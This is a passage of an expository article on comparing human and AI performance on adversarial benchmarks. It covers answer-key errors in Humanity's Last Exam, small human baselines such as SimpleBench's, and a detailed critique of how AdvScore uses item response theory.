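Outside reviewers still found many problems. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent specialists to examine the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). They found that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at about 29% and reports that the exam's experts had spent only a few minutes on each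 question.

FutureHouse criticised a question that asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that laboratories have made only five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that studies of the Earth's noble gases don't include it. A model that named a naturally occurring gas would have been marked wrong for a defensible answer.

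The makers responded with their own review in biology, chemistry and health, which found disagreement on about 18% of questions. The figure rose to 25% if one expert's objection was enough to count. That rule probably exaggerates the problem. If each expert wrongly objects to 5% of sound questions, at least one of three experts will object to about 14% of them. But the 18% may be too low, because the makers let authors answer objections, and authors have a reason to defend their questions.

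Physicists reached similar figures in September 2026. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues needed physics problems for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of how well models check reasoning. They took the exam's text-only physics questions with exact answers, removed those that tested only recall, and closely reviewed the remaining 99. The official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible.

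That count leaves out some other faults. During the main study, which used 90 of the 99 questions, Yeadon and colleagues dropped another 11. Some contradicted themselves or described imaginary laws of physics too loosely to give a unique answer. Others had several defensible answers. One question about metal fatigue required a value for the maximum number of loading cycles. The official answer assumed ten million, but one million is equally standard. Yeadon and colleagues also corrected the official answers to 14 of the 79 questions they kept, so at least 25 of the 90, or 28%, had some fault.

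| Checked by | Questions | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exam's makers | All subjects | Disagreement that survived discussion | 15.4% |
| The exam's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement that survived review | 18% |
| The exam's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | One expert's objection | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | Contradiction by published research | About 29% |
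| Yeadon and colleagues | Physics | Wrong or impossible answer | 16% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Physics | Any of the faults above | At least 28% |

Much of the spread seems to come from differences in what the checkers counted. Three estimates are between 15% and 18%, and the other three, which mostly use looser definitions, are between 25% and 29%. Even the lower range affects comparisons with people. The makers describe "a marked gap" between models and the expert human frontier, but a reader who assumes that experts would score 100% overstates this gap by about 15 points, because experts reject about that share of the official answers.

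Errors in the answer key also lower the models' scores directly. Three leading models got 65% of the 79 physics questions right when graded against the corrected answers. If they did as well on the 14 questions with corrected answers as on the rest, they would have scored about 53% against the original answers.

### The 2026 revisions

The makers maintain a corrected version called HLE-Rolling. Its September 2026 release followed a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. The makers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set. If they judged difficulty by what models get wrong, as they did in the original selection, the swap could have added new faulty questions while the checks removed old ones.

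HLE-Diamond is a refined version of HLE with 1,000 questions, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* divides into 500 on reasoning and 500 on knowledge. The best model in its October 2026 results, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 68% overall, 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge. The lower score on knowledge could mean that models don't know enough obscure facts, or that more of the official answers in that half are wrong.

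Artificial Analysis published no error rate for the questions, but these scores put a rough upper limit on the share that are faulty. An official answer that a strong model reaches on its own is probably right, since a model would seldom make the same mistake as the question's author. Claude missed about 22% of the reasoning questions and 42% of the knowledge questions, so the faulty shares are probably no higher than that. They could be far lower, and experts would have to check the questions Claude missed to find out.

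### Can disagreement be a sign of difficulty?

Filtering existing questions also favours disputed ones. Phang and colleagues found that when a stronger model did the filtering, people agreed less on the questions that remained. Five crowdworkers had labelled each question, and the dataset's original builders had kept only those on which at least three agreed. The questions that AFLite removed in its first pass had high agreement, whichever model did the filtering.

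The surplus of disputed questions appeared with every filtering model, so Phang and colleagues expected it to remain even if a varied group of models did the filtering. We would expect this pattern from the worked example, but some of the disputed questions may simply be hard.

Humanity's Last Exam defends disputed questions on similar grounds. In several cases, only one reviewer identified the decades-old paper or basic concept that settled the answer. Some questions rest on a contributor's own experiments, which a literature search may not confirm. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, but outside reviewers treated them as open-ended.

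Citing a paper that the other experts had forgotten is a good defence of a disputed answer, because they can read it and change their minds. In the makers' own review, counting only questions that more than one expert objected to cut the disputed share from 25% to 18%. Appealing to unpublished experience is a weaker defence, because a contributor who had misread an experiment would do the same. Other experts also can't easily check such experience, yet the makers promise that every solution is "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

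### Independent answers, editing and the spread of opinion

The simplest remedy is to have people answer each question without seeing the official answer. Suppose three experts try each of the 240 questions that passed the filter in the earlier example. Each expert has a 60% chance of answering a valid question correctly, but only a 10% chance of matching the official answer to a faulty one.

| Experts who must match the official answer | Valid questions kept, out of 190 | Faulty share of the test |
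|---|---|---|
| No check | 190 | 21% |
| At least one | 178 | 7% |
| At least two | 123 | 1% |
| All three | 41 | 0.1% |

Requiring two matches removes nearly all the faulty questions, but it also discards a third of the valid ones. It especially discards those that people find hard, and so widens the human–model gap. The method also fails if the experts share the writer's mistake, and in a narrow field it may be impossible to find three people who can answer.

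Expert editors can save those hard questions by correcting a wrong answer or adding a missing assumption. Yeadon and colleagues, for example, replaced 14 official answers instead of discarding the questions. But editing takes time, and an editor who starts from the official solution may accept a plausible error. Benchmark builders could reduce the work by sending editors only the questions that the best models fail. On HLE-Diamond, editors would then check the 320 questions that Claude failed. They would miss any question on which the model and the author had made the same mistake, so their corrections could raise the model's score but would hardly ever lower it.

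Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more human answers to questions on which people reasonably disagree, and scoring a model on how well it predicts the spread of those answers. Suppose 60% of people think that one statement follows from another and 40% think it doesn't. Under ordinary scoring, a model that gives the minority answer gets no credit. Under the proposal, a model scores best by predicting the 60–40 split, and loses marks if it is certain of either answer.

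Scoring a model on how well it predicts people's answers suits questions of interpretation but not questions of fact. If four chemists in five believe something false, the model would score higher by predicting their error than by giving the correct answer. AdvScore, the formula behind the trivia prizes, instead penalises questions on which experts disagree. Both approaches need many answers to each question. When three of five people choose a label, the share of all people who would choose it could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

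## Which people the models are compared with, and tests written to mislead people

Testing only a few people also makes the human score uncertain. SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning about space, time and social situations, and includes some outright trick questions. Its makers wanted questions that people would find fairly easy but the models of the time would not. Its human score of 83.7% comes from testing nine people.

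According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, a page by a research institute that tracks AI progress, the test has 213 six-option questions, and a model's score is its average over five runs. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a summary by a browser company, reports that the nine people each answered only 25 questions, chosen at random. Their 225 answers amount to about one per question, too few to show whether people in general find any particular question easy. All nine were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics.

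Even if the nine people tested on SimpleBench were equally good at such questions, luck alone means that the true average for people like them could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 88%. Differences between the people would widen that range. This uncertainty hardly mattered when the test launched, because the model o1-preview scored only 41.7%, but the scores from September 2026 are much closer to the human average. On the November 2025 leaderboard, GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, below the 17% expected from guessing, probably because the questions steered it towards particular wrong answers.

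| Answerer | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| Nine people | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |

All five models score within the plausible range for people. According to a newsletter by Doroshenko, Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead by June 2026. The SimpleBench team wrote at the time that people outperformed every model it had tested, but it has since crossed out that sentence and the words "Still Surpasses" in the site's heading. Nine people are too few to support either the earlier human lead of two points or the current model lead of three.

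The nine people may also differ from the people a reader has in mind. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends that researchers who compare people with algorithms give both the same questions and recruit an adequate number of people who are new to the task. Each person's 25 questions were selected at random, which makes them a fair sample of the test but doesn't make up for having only nine people.

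### One group, several scores

Test builders also have to decide what counts as the human score. They can report the average person's score, the best person's score, or the share of questions that at least one person in the group could answer.

The online post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* shows how much this decision can matter. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are earlier tests in the same series as the grid games of ARC-AGI-3. The human score of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 came from one person who tried all 100 puzzles in a private set. The leaderboard gives people 100% on ARC-AGI-2, which makes the newer test look slightly easier for them, although its designers meant it to be harder. According to the post, the designers' technical paper implies that the figure should be about 53%.

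The same thing can happen with ARC-AGI-3, which includes a game if at least two people finish it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of attempts and successes for each game. In twelve of the games, people made 151 attempts and succeeded in 68, or 45%. The success rate ranged from 2 in 12 on one game to 9 in 13 on another. At least two attempts at every game succeeded, so a builder could also say that people solved 100% of the games. A model that finished six of the twelve games would score 50%, which is five points above the success rate of human attempts but 50 points below the 100% figure.

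### Checking people before models

*HumanSightBench*, a visual test published in November 2026, has no overall human score. It instead requires three adults to solve every question before any model's result can affect whether the question is kept. They have 60 seconds and may zoom in on the picture but not edit it. If one of them makes a mistake on an otherwise sound question, a further independent review can still let it in.

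In most adversarial writing, people check only the questions that a model has already answered wrongly. Here people checked the questions first, so the builders had no reason to be lenient with a doubtful one just because models fail it. This makes it more convincing that people can answer the 2,876 questions.

It doesn't remove the selection effect, however, because the builders then discarded questions that were too easy for models. They don't report which models they used, what cutoff they applied, or how many questions they discarded. They also based some of their categories on failures they had already seen in models.

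The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the questions overall and 27.5% of those about counting. Comparing these scores with 100% for people would be misleading, because new people would not get everything right. Suppose 95% of people can solve each question in one half of the candidates, and 60% can solve each question in the other half. People would average 77.5% on all the candidates, and new people would average 88% on the questions that three people in a row had solved. The human check would have raised their score by about ten points, but not to 100%.

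The scoring also favoured the models by requiring only one right answer in three tries, which gave them higher scores than a single try would have.

One published example also suggests that the human check is less strict than it sounds. The task is to count the rings in a picture that have the same colour as a marked ring, and the official answer is 106. To finish in 60 seconds, a person would have to find and count nearly two matching rings every second, even though reviewers are supposed to flag questions that need "extensive manual counting". Four leading models failed this question. If other counting questions are like it, people in a hurry may share part of the models' weakness at counting.

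### A game in which people fool each other

The writers of these tests wanted people to succeed. In the game that Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues (2021) built for *Fool Me Twice*, Google employees instead tried to mislead one another. One player reads a Wikipedia page and writes a true or false claim that will be hard to judge. Another player sees two claims and has to pick the false one.

A player earns up to 120 points for a correct choice. That number falls over time and with each piece of evidence the player requests, and the writer receives the points the player gives up. But the writer gets nothing if the player chooses wrongly. Writers therefore score best with claims that people can judge correctly only with time and help, which discourages writers from submitting impossible or faulty claims.

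Eisenschlos and colleagues found that, in early trials without a time limit, players searched the text for tiny clues that probably weren't there. Adding a time limit made the game more fun, but it also means that the human score measures how people perform under time pressure.

Players chose correctly 79.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also trained BERT on about 10,000 of the claims. Given the evidence that the writer had marked, it judged 78.1% of new claims correctly.

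These nearly equal scores come from different tasks. BERT judged one claim at a time, whereas players saw two, and a player who recognised either could work out the other. Suppose players have the same chance of knowing whether each claim is true, and otherwise guess. To get 79.6% of the pairs right, they would need to know only 36% of the claims, and they would score about 68% on single claims. By this estimate, BERT was about ten points ahead.

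BERT also saw evidence without a penalty, while players had to give up points to see any. When it used passages found by a search system, its best score was 64.2%, about four points below the estimate for people. The same model can therefore score above or below the same people, depending on how its evidence is found.

The claims were also aimed at a search system. The game showed writers which sentences the system would find for their claim and highlighted the words that gave it away, so that the writers could replace them. The players' hints also came from an automatic search, so a claim that misdirected the search could mislead a player reading its results. One writer claimed that "Prince Hal" became a top executive after retiring from baseball. A search for this finds how the pitcher Hal Newhouser got his nickname and what he invested in, but not his later career as a bank vice president.

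Unlike many test builders, Eisenschlos and colleagues kept almost all the claims that people got wrong. They examined the 25 claims with the worst human results and deleted only the three that were faulty. Removing hard questions therefore did little to raise the human score of 79.6%.

The BERT results date from 2021, and today's models are far stronger. A new comparison would have a further problem, because a current model may have been trained on the test material. The researchers put the claims and their answers online in 2021, and the evidence comes from Wikipedia.

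### The bat and the ball

The questions in the cognitive reflection test were written to mislead people, not AI models. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the person has to work out the price of the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

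Shane Frederick, who introduced the three-question test in 2005, gave it to more than 3,000 people, most of them at American universities. They averaged 1.24 correct answers. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) averaged 2.18, and students at the University of Toledo averaged 0.57. A model that always got two questions right would seem slightly worse than the MIT students and more than three times as good as the Toledo students.

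Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, gave such questions to a series of models. GPT-3 made intuitive mistakes that strikingly resembled people's, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided them. The researchers also used semantic illusions, which are questions with a false detail that people tend to overlook, such as how many animals of each kind Moses, rather than Noah, took on the ark. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, report the same pattern, but that paper is an earlier version of the same study, not independent evidence.

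By 2023, the better models no longer fell for one kind of question written to mislead people. Such a test favors models, much as a test of a model's failures favors people, so the results don't show that GPT-4 reasoned more carefully than people in general.

Training is another possible explanation. The bat-and-ball problem appears in many books, articles and web pages, usually with the solution. The blog post *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* warns that high scores may come from "approximate retrieval", in which a model solves a problem by its resemblance to ones it has seen. Researchers can change the objects and the prices to stop a model from repeating "5 cents", but a model trained on many explanations of the trick may still recognise it.

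A person who already knows the bat-and-ball puzzle has the same advantage. Researchers can ask people whether they have seen it before and exclude those who have, but it is much harder to find a capable language model that wasn't trained on it.

### What a wrong answer shows about ability

Wrong answers to the bat-and-ball problem aren't usually taken as evidence that people can't subtract. Many people who answer "10 cents" see their mistake as soon as someone asks them to add up the two prices.

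Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. A failure can come from a lack of competence or from an obstacle to showing it, such as limited memory, poor eyesight or an awkward way of giving the answer. The paper argues that researchers should allow for the second possibility with machines too.

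Psychologists have long had this problem with infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. When researchers showed infants objects that seemed to float in mid-air, the infants stared longer, as if surprised. They apparently expected things to fall but had too little control of their hands to show it.

This reasoning could excuse almost any failure, since one can always blame another obstacle. Firestone's other example shows how to limit it. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are unsuitable. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because the difference remained after the researchers removed the obstacle, it became much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability.

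Firestone recommends putting human limits on machines, putting machines' limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. For *HumanSightBench*, researchers could give models 60 seconds per question, show people the resized pictures that some of the models received, or let models zoom in as people did. If the gap remained after all three changes, a real difference in vision would be a much more likely explanation.

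Adversarial writers often look for the kind of obstacle that Firestone describes. If a model fails a trick question but answers correctly once someone removes the misleading detail, it has the relevant knowledge and the detail got in the way. The failure is real, but it is the same kind of mistake people make when they answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem.

### Bias in judging machines

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) thinks the human side of such comparisons gets too little scrutiny. He uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

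Critics often object that neural networks need far more practice than people. The Go program AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol, the champion it beat, could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that people also learn from many more examples than common sense suggests. He argues that this objection and several others to neural networks rest on an unfair comparison, but he doesn't claim to have shown that networks think like people.

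Researchers often assume that a task is "easy for humans" without checking. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* discusses a set of virtual tasks, based on experiments with animals and children, that earlier researchers had said people could solve easily. Nobody had tested this in the virtual version, where reaction times or unfamiliar controls might make the tasks harder. In animal research, scientists had assumed that tasks such as bending a wire into a hook were simple for people, but found that they weren't when they tested people on them.

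Buckner's complaint applies to any adversarial test whose human score is a guess. It applies less to SimpleBench, whose makers tested people, though not many.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two mistakes that people make about language models. The first, auxiliary oversight, is overlooking a side demand of a task that keeps a competent model from succeeding. For example, a model might identify the right option but lose the mark because it answers in a sentence when the marking program accepts only a single letter. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites experiments in which such demands hid what models could do.

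Their other mistake, mechanistic chauvinism, is to deny a model's competence just because it solves a problem differently from people. A person who solves the bat-and-ball problem may first have to suppress the intuitive but wrong answer of 10 cents. If a model goes straight to the equation, that alone is no reason to say it hasn't solved the problem.

This seems right as long as the model's method works on new problems. If the method fails on problems unlike any in the model's training, the objection is that it is too narrow, rather than that it is unlike ours. Adversarial questions can help show whether it is too narrow, because a writer can keep changing a problem until the familiar pattern no longer gives the right answer.

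### The case for human standards

Some researchers hold that systems that will do people's work should be judged on tasks people find easy. A shop that replaces a clerk with a model needs the model to read receipts correctly. It doesn't matter to the shop whether a misread receipt comes from weak vision or from software that shrank the picture.

Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam on this view. They looked for questions that are easy to explain, easy to solve and surprising for a leading model to fail. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They argue that models can't be safely deployed based on their best results, and that developers need to measure and raise models' minimum performance.

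This view is compatible with much of the case for fair comparison. Firestone's distinction helps researchers identify a model's underlying knowledge, but an employer depends on its performance. Millière and Rathkopf object to applying human standards "without adequate justification", and there is good justification when other people rely on the results of a job.

The fact that a task is easy for people doesn't show that a job requires it. A clerk may never have to count steaming mugs, but may have to compare thousands of receipts, which people find slow and tedious. Choosing questions because a failure would be surprising also favours tasks at which people expect models to look foolish, and these need not be the tasks that matter most at work. A better test for the shop would use its own receipts and compare the model with clerks who have their usual time and tools.

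In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work and judged the results by the standard it expects of employees. None of the six met it, including the two that lead the institute's own index of AI capabilities. Epoch AI did not search for trick questions, so the result is better evidence of whether the models could do that work than an adversarial score would be. But the standard is one research institute's, and an employer with different staff might set it higher or lower.

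## Item response theory with people and models on one ability scale

A strong answerer can score 80% on hard questions, and a mediocre one can score the same on easy questions. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical methods that is meant to tell these cases apart by estimating the answerer's ability and the questions' properties together. Many large exams use it. If people and AI models could share one ability scale, a comparison between them would depend less on which questions a test includes. Sung and colleagues built AdvScore, the measure behind the AdvQA trivia prizes, on this idea.

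### The two-parameter model

IRT describes an answerer's ability with a single number, θ (theta). An item's difficulty, b, is a number on the same scale, where zero is usually the average ability of some group. An answerer whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the chance rises as θ − b grows.

The difference θ − b can be any number, but a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the difference into a probability. It gives 12% for x = −2, 50% for x = 0 and 88% for x = 2.

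Items also differ in how sharply they separate strong answerers from weak ones. This property is the item's discrimination, a, and it multiplies the difference:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Statisticians call this the two-parameter model because each item has its own values of two numbers, a and b. ("Model" here means a formula, not an AI system.) Take an item with b = 1 and two answerers with abilities of 0 and 2. If a = 0.5, their chances of answering correctly are 38% and 62%, so their answers are only weak evidence of which one is better. If a = 3, their chances are 5% and 95%.

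Nobody can observe θ, a or b directly, so a program estimates them from a table of right and wrong answers by looking for the values that make those answers most probable. The answerers don't all have to attempt the same items. Livingston (2020), in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, explains that two sets of items answered by different groups of people can be linked if both groups also answered a third set.

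### A hard item and a bad item

Raw accuracy doesn't show whether an item is hard or badly written. Sung and colleagues compare "Who founded Tbilisi?", which is hard but clear, with "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state. Suppose the test accepts only one answer to the second question, and the results are as follows.

| Question | Weaker half of answerers | Stronger half | Everyone |
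|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded Tbilisi? | 5% | 55% | 30% |
| What is a capital of Georgia? | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Both questions have an accuracy of 30%, but accuracy depends on ability only for the first. If the two halves have abilities of −1 and 1, the first question gets a discrimination of about 1.6 and a difficulty of about 0.9. The second gets a discrimination near zero, which is a reason for the test's builders to review it. Researchers also use IRT to audit AI benchmarks, as in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026).

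The method needs some correct answers. If everybody fails an item, the data cannot show whether the question is sound but too hard for the group, or easy but with a wrong official answer.

### How AdvScore combines three quantities

The main text of the AdvScore paper uses θ for difficulty, β for ability and γ for discrimination, but an appendix swaps β and θ. Here, θ is always ability.

Sung and colleagues fit the two-parameter formula to answers from people and AI models together. They then calculate three quantities for each item.

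The first is the margin, μ. The researchers take the people whose ability is above the average for people, and average their abilities to get a single number, H. They do the same for the AI models to get M. The margin is the predicted chance that skilled people answer correctly minus the predicted chance that skilled models do:

μ = σ(a(H − b)) − σ(a(M − b))

The second quantity, δ, is meant to catch ambiguous items by measuring how much experts disagree. An expert is someone whose ability is at least one standard deviation above the human average. δ is the average distance between each expert's predicted chance of answering the item correctly and the mean of those chances. The third quantity, κ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the item reveals about answerers' abilities.

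AdvScore divides the margin by 1 + δ, as a discount for disagreement, and multiplies it by 1 + κ, as a bonus for discrimination:

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

A test's score is the average of its items' scores. Sung and colleagues calculated it for four sets of items. TrickMe contains the quiz questions that Wallace and colleagues collected, and Fool Me Twice contains the claims from the Google employees' game. Bamboogle contains general-knowledge questions that take two steps to answer, such as "What is the capital of the second largest state in the US by area?"

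| Set | Margin μ | Disagreement δ | Discrimination κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Fool Me Twice | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

For Bamboogle, dividing −0.12 by 1.11 gives −0.108, and multiplying that by 1.93 gives −0.21. The same calculation reproduces the other three scores to within 0.01, which is as close as one can expect from rounded averages. The paper's text gives TrickMe's margin as 0.13, which is actually its final score. The table gives the margin as 0.09, as does the figure in *Creating and Evaluating Human-grounded AI Tools for Challenging and Trustworthy Text* (Sung, 2025), a dissertation with a chapter on AdvScore.

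By this measure, skilled people were ahead of skilled models on AdvQA and TrickMe, and behind on the other two. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4 was among the strongest. Bamboogle's human answers came from 165 crowdworkers, while AdvQA's came from crowdworkers and eight teams of trivia experts. Some of the difference between 0.31 and −0.21 may therefore reflect who answered the questions.

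### What the bonus and the discount respond to

The bonus starts from a quantity called item information, which at ability θ is a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. Information is largest where P is 50%, because an item that someone is sure to pass or fail reveals little about their ability. Sung and colleagues take the area under the information curve across all abilities and set κ = 1 − e^(−area).

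The area has a simple value. The slope of the curve that relates ability to the chance of success is a × P × (1 − P), so information is a times the slope, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also notes. Adding up a slope gives the total rise, and this curve always rises from 0 to 1. The area is therefore a × 1 = a, and

κ = 1 − e^(−a)

So the bonus depends only on discrimination. An item with a = 1 gets a κ of 0.63, one with a = 2 gets 0.86 and one with a = 4 gets 0.98. An item far too hard for anyone tested gets the same bonus as an equally discriminating item of medium difficulty, but this does little harm because its margin will be close to zero.

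Fool Me Twice's low κ of 0.22 may come partly from its format. Someone who guesses will get about half of true-or-false claims right, but the two-parameter formula gives the weakest answerers almost no chance of being right. Suppose answerers with abilities of −1 and 1 know the answer 10% and 90% of the time and otherwise guess. They will be right 55% and 95% of the time. This lowers the fitted discrimination from 2.2 to 1.4 and κ from 0.89 to 0.75. Guessing alone can't explain a κ as low as 0.22, so the claims probably also separated strong answerers from weak ones poorly. A three-parameter version of IRT, which adds a number for how easy an item is to guess, would suit such a test better.

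More seriously, the discount can miss an ambiguous question and penalize a clear one. If an ambiguous question makes experts choose between two answers at random, ability makes no difference, so a is close to zero and the formula predicts a 50% chance for every expert. This makes δ zero, so the question gets no discount. For a clear, demanding question with a = 3 and b = 1.5, two experts with abilities of 1 and 2 have predicted chances of 18% and 82%. This makes δ 0.32, and the question loses almost a quarter of its score because it separates the two experts by ability.

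A footnote in the paper describes a partial remedy. Where the researchers had identified experts by hand, they used those experts' actual answers. If half of them gave the accepted answer to the Georgia question, δ would be 0.5 and the question's score would fall by a third. But this would also lower the score of a clear question that half of the experts couldn't answer.

When the margin is negative, the discount for disagreement also raises the score instead of lowering it. Sung and colleagues illustrate a poor item with the question "In what country is the world largest desalination plant?" They call it ambiguous and say that no person or model answered it correctly. Its margin is −0.192, its δ is 0.147 and its κ is 0.98, which gives a score of −0.331. With no disagreement (δ = 0), the score would have been −0.380.

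The κ of 0.98 is also surprising, because Sung and colleagues expect ambiguous questions to have low discrimination. Their fit may explain it, because they assume in advance that difficulties cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 1, which makes a very large b unlikely. The program can instead account for an item that everyone fails by raising a. With b = 2, an answerer of average ability has a 12% chance of answering correctly if a = 1, but only a 0.03% chance if a = 4. An item may therefore look highly discriminating just because nobody could answer it.

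### Why every item favours the same side

An adversarial item should favour people more than other items do. The two-parameter formula can't represent an item that favours people in a test where models have the higher ability, or the reverse.

This follows from the formula for the margin. The logistic function always rises, so if *a* is positive, the group with the higher ability has the higher predicted chance of answering correctly, whatever the item's difficulty. The margin is therefore positive on every item if H is above M, and negative on every item if H is below M. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that an answerer with higher ability has a higher predicted chance on every item. Sung and colleagues keep *a* positive by using a distribution that excludes negative values.

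Suppose skilled people have an ability of 1 and skilled models an ability of 0, and three items all have a = 1.

| Difficulty b | Skilled people | Skilled models | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95% | 88% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 12% | 5% | 0.07 |

The middle item has more than three times the margin of the others because its difficulty happens to lie halfway between the two groups' abilities. Its writer didn't find anything that models are bad at.

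Suppose that 20% of these people and 90% of these models answer a fourth item correctly. A curve that fit these results would have to fall as ability rises, which is impossible when a is positive. The closest the program can get is an almost flat curve, which gives both groups about a 55% chance of answering correctly (if they are equally large) and gives the item a margin just above zero. The item would therefore be rated very slightly adversarial against models, even though it strongly favours them.

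The published scores largely fit this pattern. Sung and colleagues report that every AdvQA question had a positive AdvScore. Yet in what was almost certainly the same competition, eight of the edited questions were each answered correctly by at least one machine but by no human team.

A Bamboogle question shows the reverse. People correctly answered "What was the founding date of the university in which Plutonium was discovered?" 45.2% of the time and models 16.7%, but the question's AdvScore is −0.365. Solving the formula for the fitted margin gives about −0.21, so the fit predicts that skilled models will beat skilled people by 21 points on a question where people led by 28.5.

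The margin compares only skilled answerers, while the raw percentages include everyone. This difference probably doesn't explain the reversal. Even if half of the models counted as skilled and gave all of the models' correct answers, that half would have been right 33% of the time, which is still below the average for all people.

Sung and colleagues cite this question and several like it as evidence that raw success rates mislead and that AdvScore is more reliable. Their argument would be reasonable if the raw gap rested on a handful of answers. The fit pulls a lucky result on one item towards what the other items suggest, which is often sensible when the estimate is noisy. On an AdvQA question about the colour of the sky in a painting by Aivazovsky, for instance, people beat models by 58 points, but the score implies a margin of only about 11. On the plutonium question, however, the margin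 implied by AdvScore would stay negative even if a million people and a million models had answered with the same results, as long as skilled models remained more able on Bamboogle as a whole.

Two published numbers for one Fool Me Twice claim, that Henry I took the throne in 1100, are hard to reconcile. The claim has a margin of +0.02, compared with an average of −0.05 for the set, and its κ is 0.01, so its curve is almost flat. Even allowing for rounding, such a curve gives a margin of 0.02 only if skilled people and skilled models are at least four units apart on the ability scale. That is four times the standard deviation the fit assumes for answerers, so at least one of the two numbers probably comes from a different calculation.

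### Is one scale good enough?

According to Livingston, the main assumption of IRT is that a test taker's chance of answering any item correctly depends on only one characteristic of that person. Many real exams violate this assumption. A history exam, for example, may have items on government, technology and art, and some students will know more about one topic than another. Livingston says such an exam can still come close enough to measuring a single characteristic for IRT to work well.

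A defender could say the same about AdvScore, and researchers already use IRT to evaluate AI models for other purposes, such as safety testing in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026). But a history examiner can treat differences between topics as a nuisance that averages out. In an adversarial test, researchers want to measure how people and models differ in what they find hard, so a formula that ignores those differences leaves out the main result.

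These differences can be large even between two AI models. Luo and colleagues describe two versions of Mistral 7B that got 109 and 113 right out of 250 questions about humorous changes to names. A single ability scale would place them close together, but one was ahead by about 30 points when the correct option was A, and the other was ahead by about 35 points when it was C.

The differences between people and models are even harder to fit on one scale. *Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024) fitted an item response model with several kinds of ability to the answers that 155 quiz players and about 70 AI systems gave to ordinary Quizbowl questions. Its predictions improved as more kinds of ability were added, up to five.

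People did best on questions that hint at their answer through a story and avoid names. Large language models often beat them on questions about history and events, such as one about a man who died from a crossbow bolt while besieging a castle. Most of the human "players" were groups of 5 to 15 people whose answers the researchers combined, so their abilities are not those of typical individuals. Still, a question writer who moved from history to indirect stories could raise people's position on a single scale even if the skills of people and models stayed the same.

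Difficulty has the same problem as ability. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated items' difficulties from language models' answers and compared them with measures of how hard the items are for people. The two were mostly only weakly related. On MMLU-Pro, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, they were mostly unrelated or negatively related. A single b for each item is therefore a compromise between its difficulty for people and its difficulty for models.

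One of IRT's best-known advantages is that an item's estimated difficulty and discrimination should not depend on who takes the test. *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, a textbook, demonstrates this with a computer exercise in which the program recovers the same curve from a group with abilities between −3 and −1 as from a group with abilities between 1 and 3. But the exercise generates all its answers from a single curve, whereas researchers comparing people and models would have to find out whether one curve describes both groups. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people, calls this condition measurement invariance and considers it necessary for a valid comparison.

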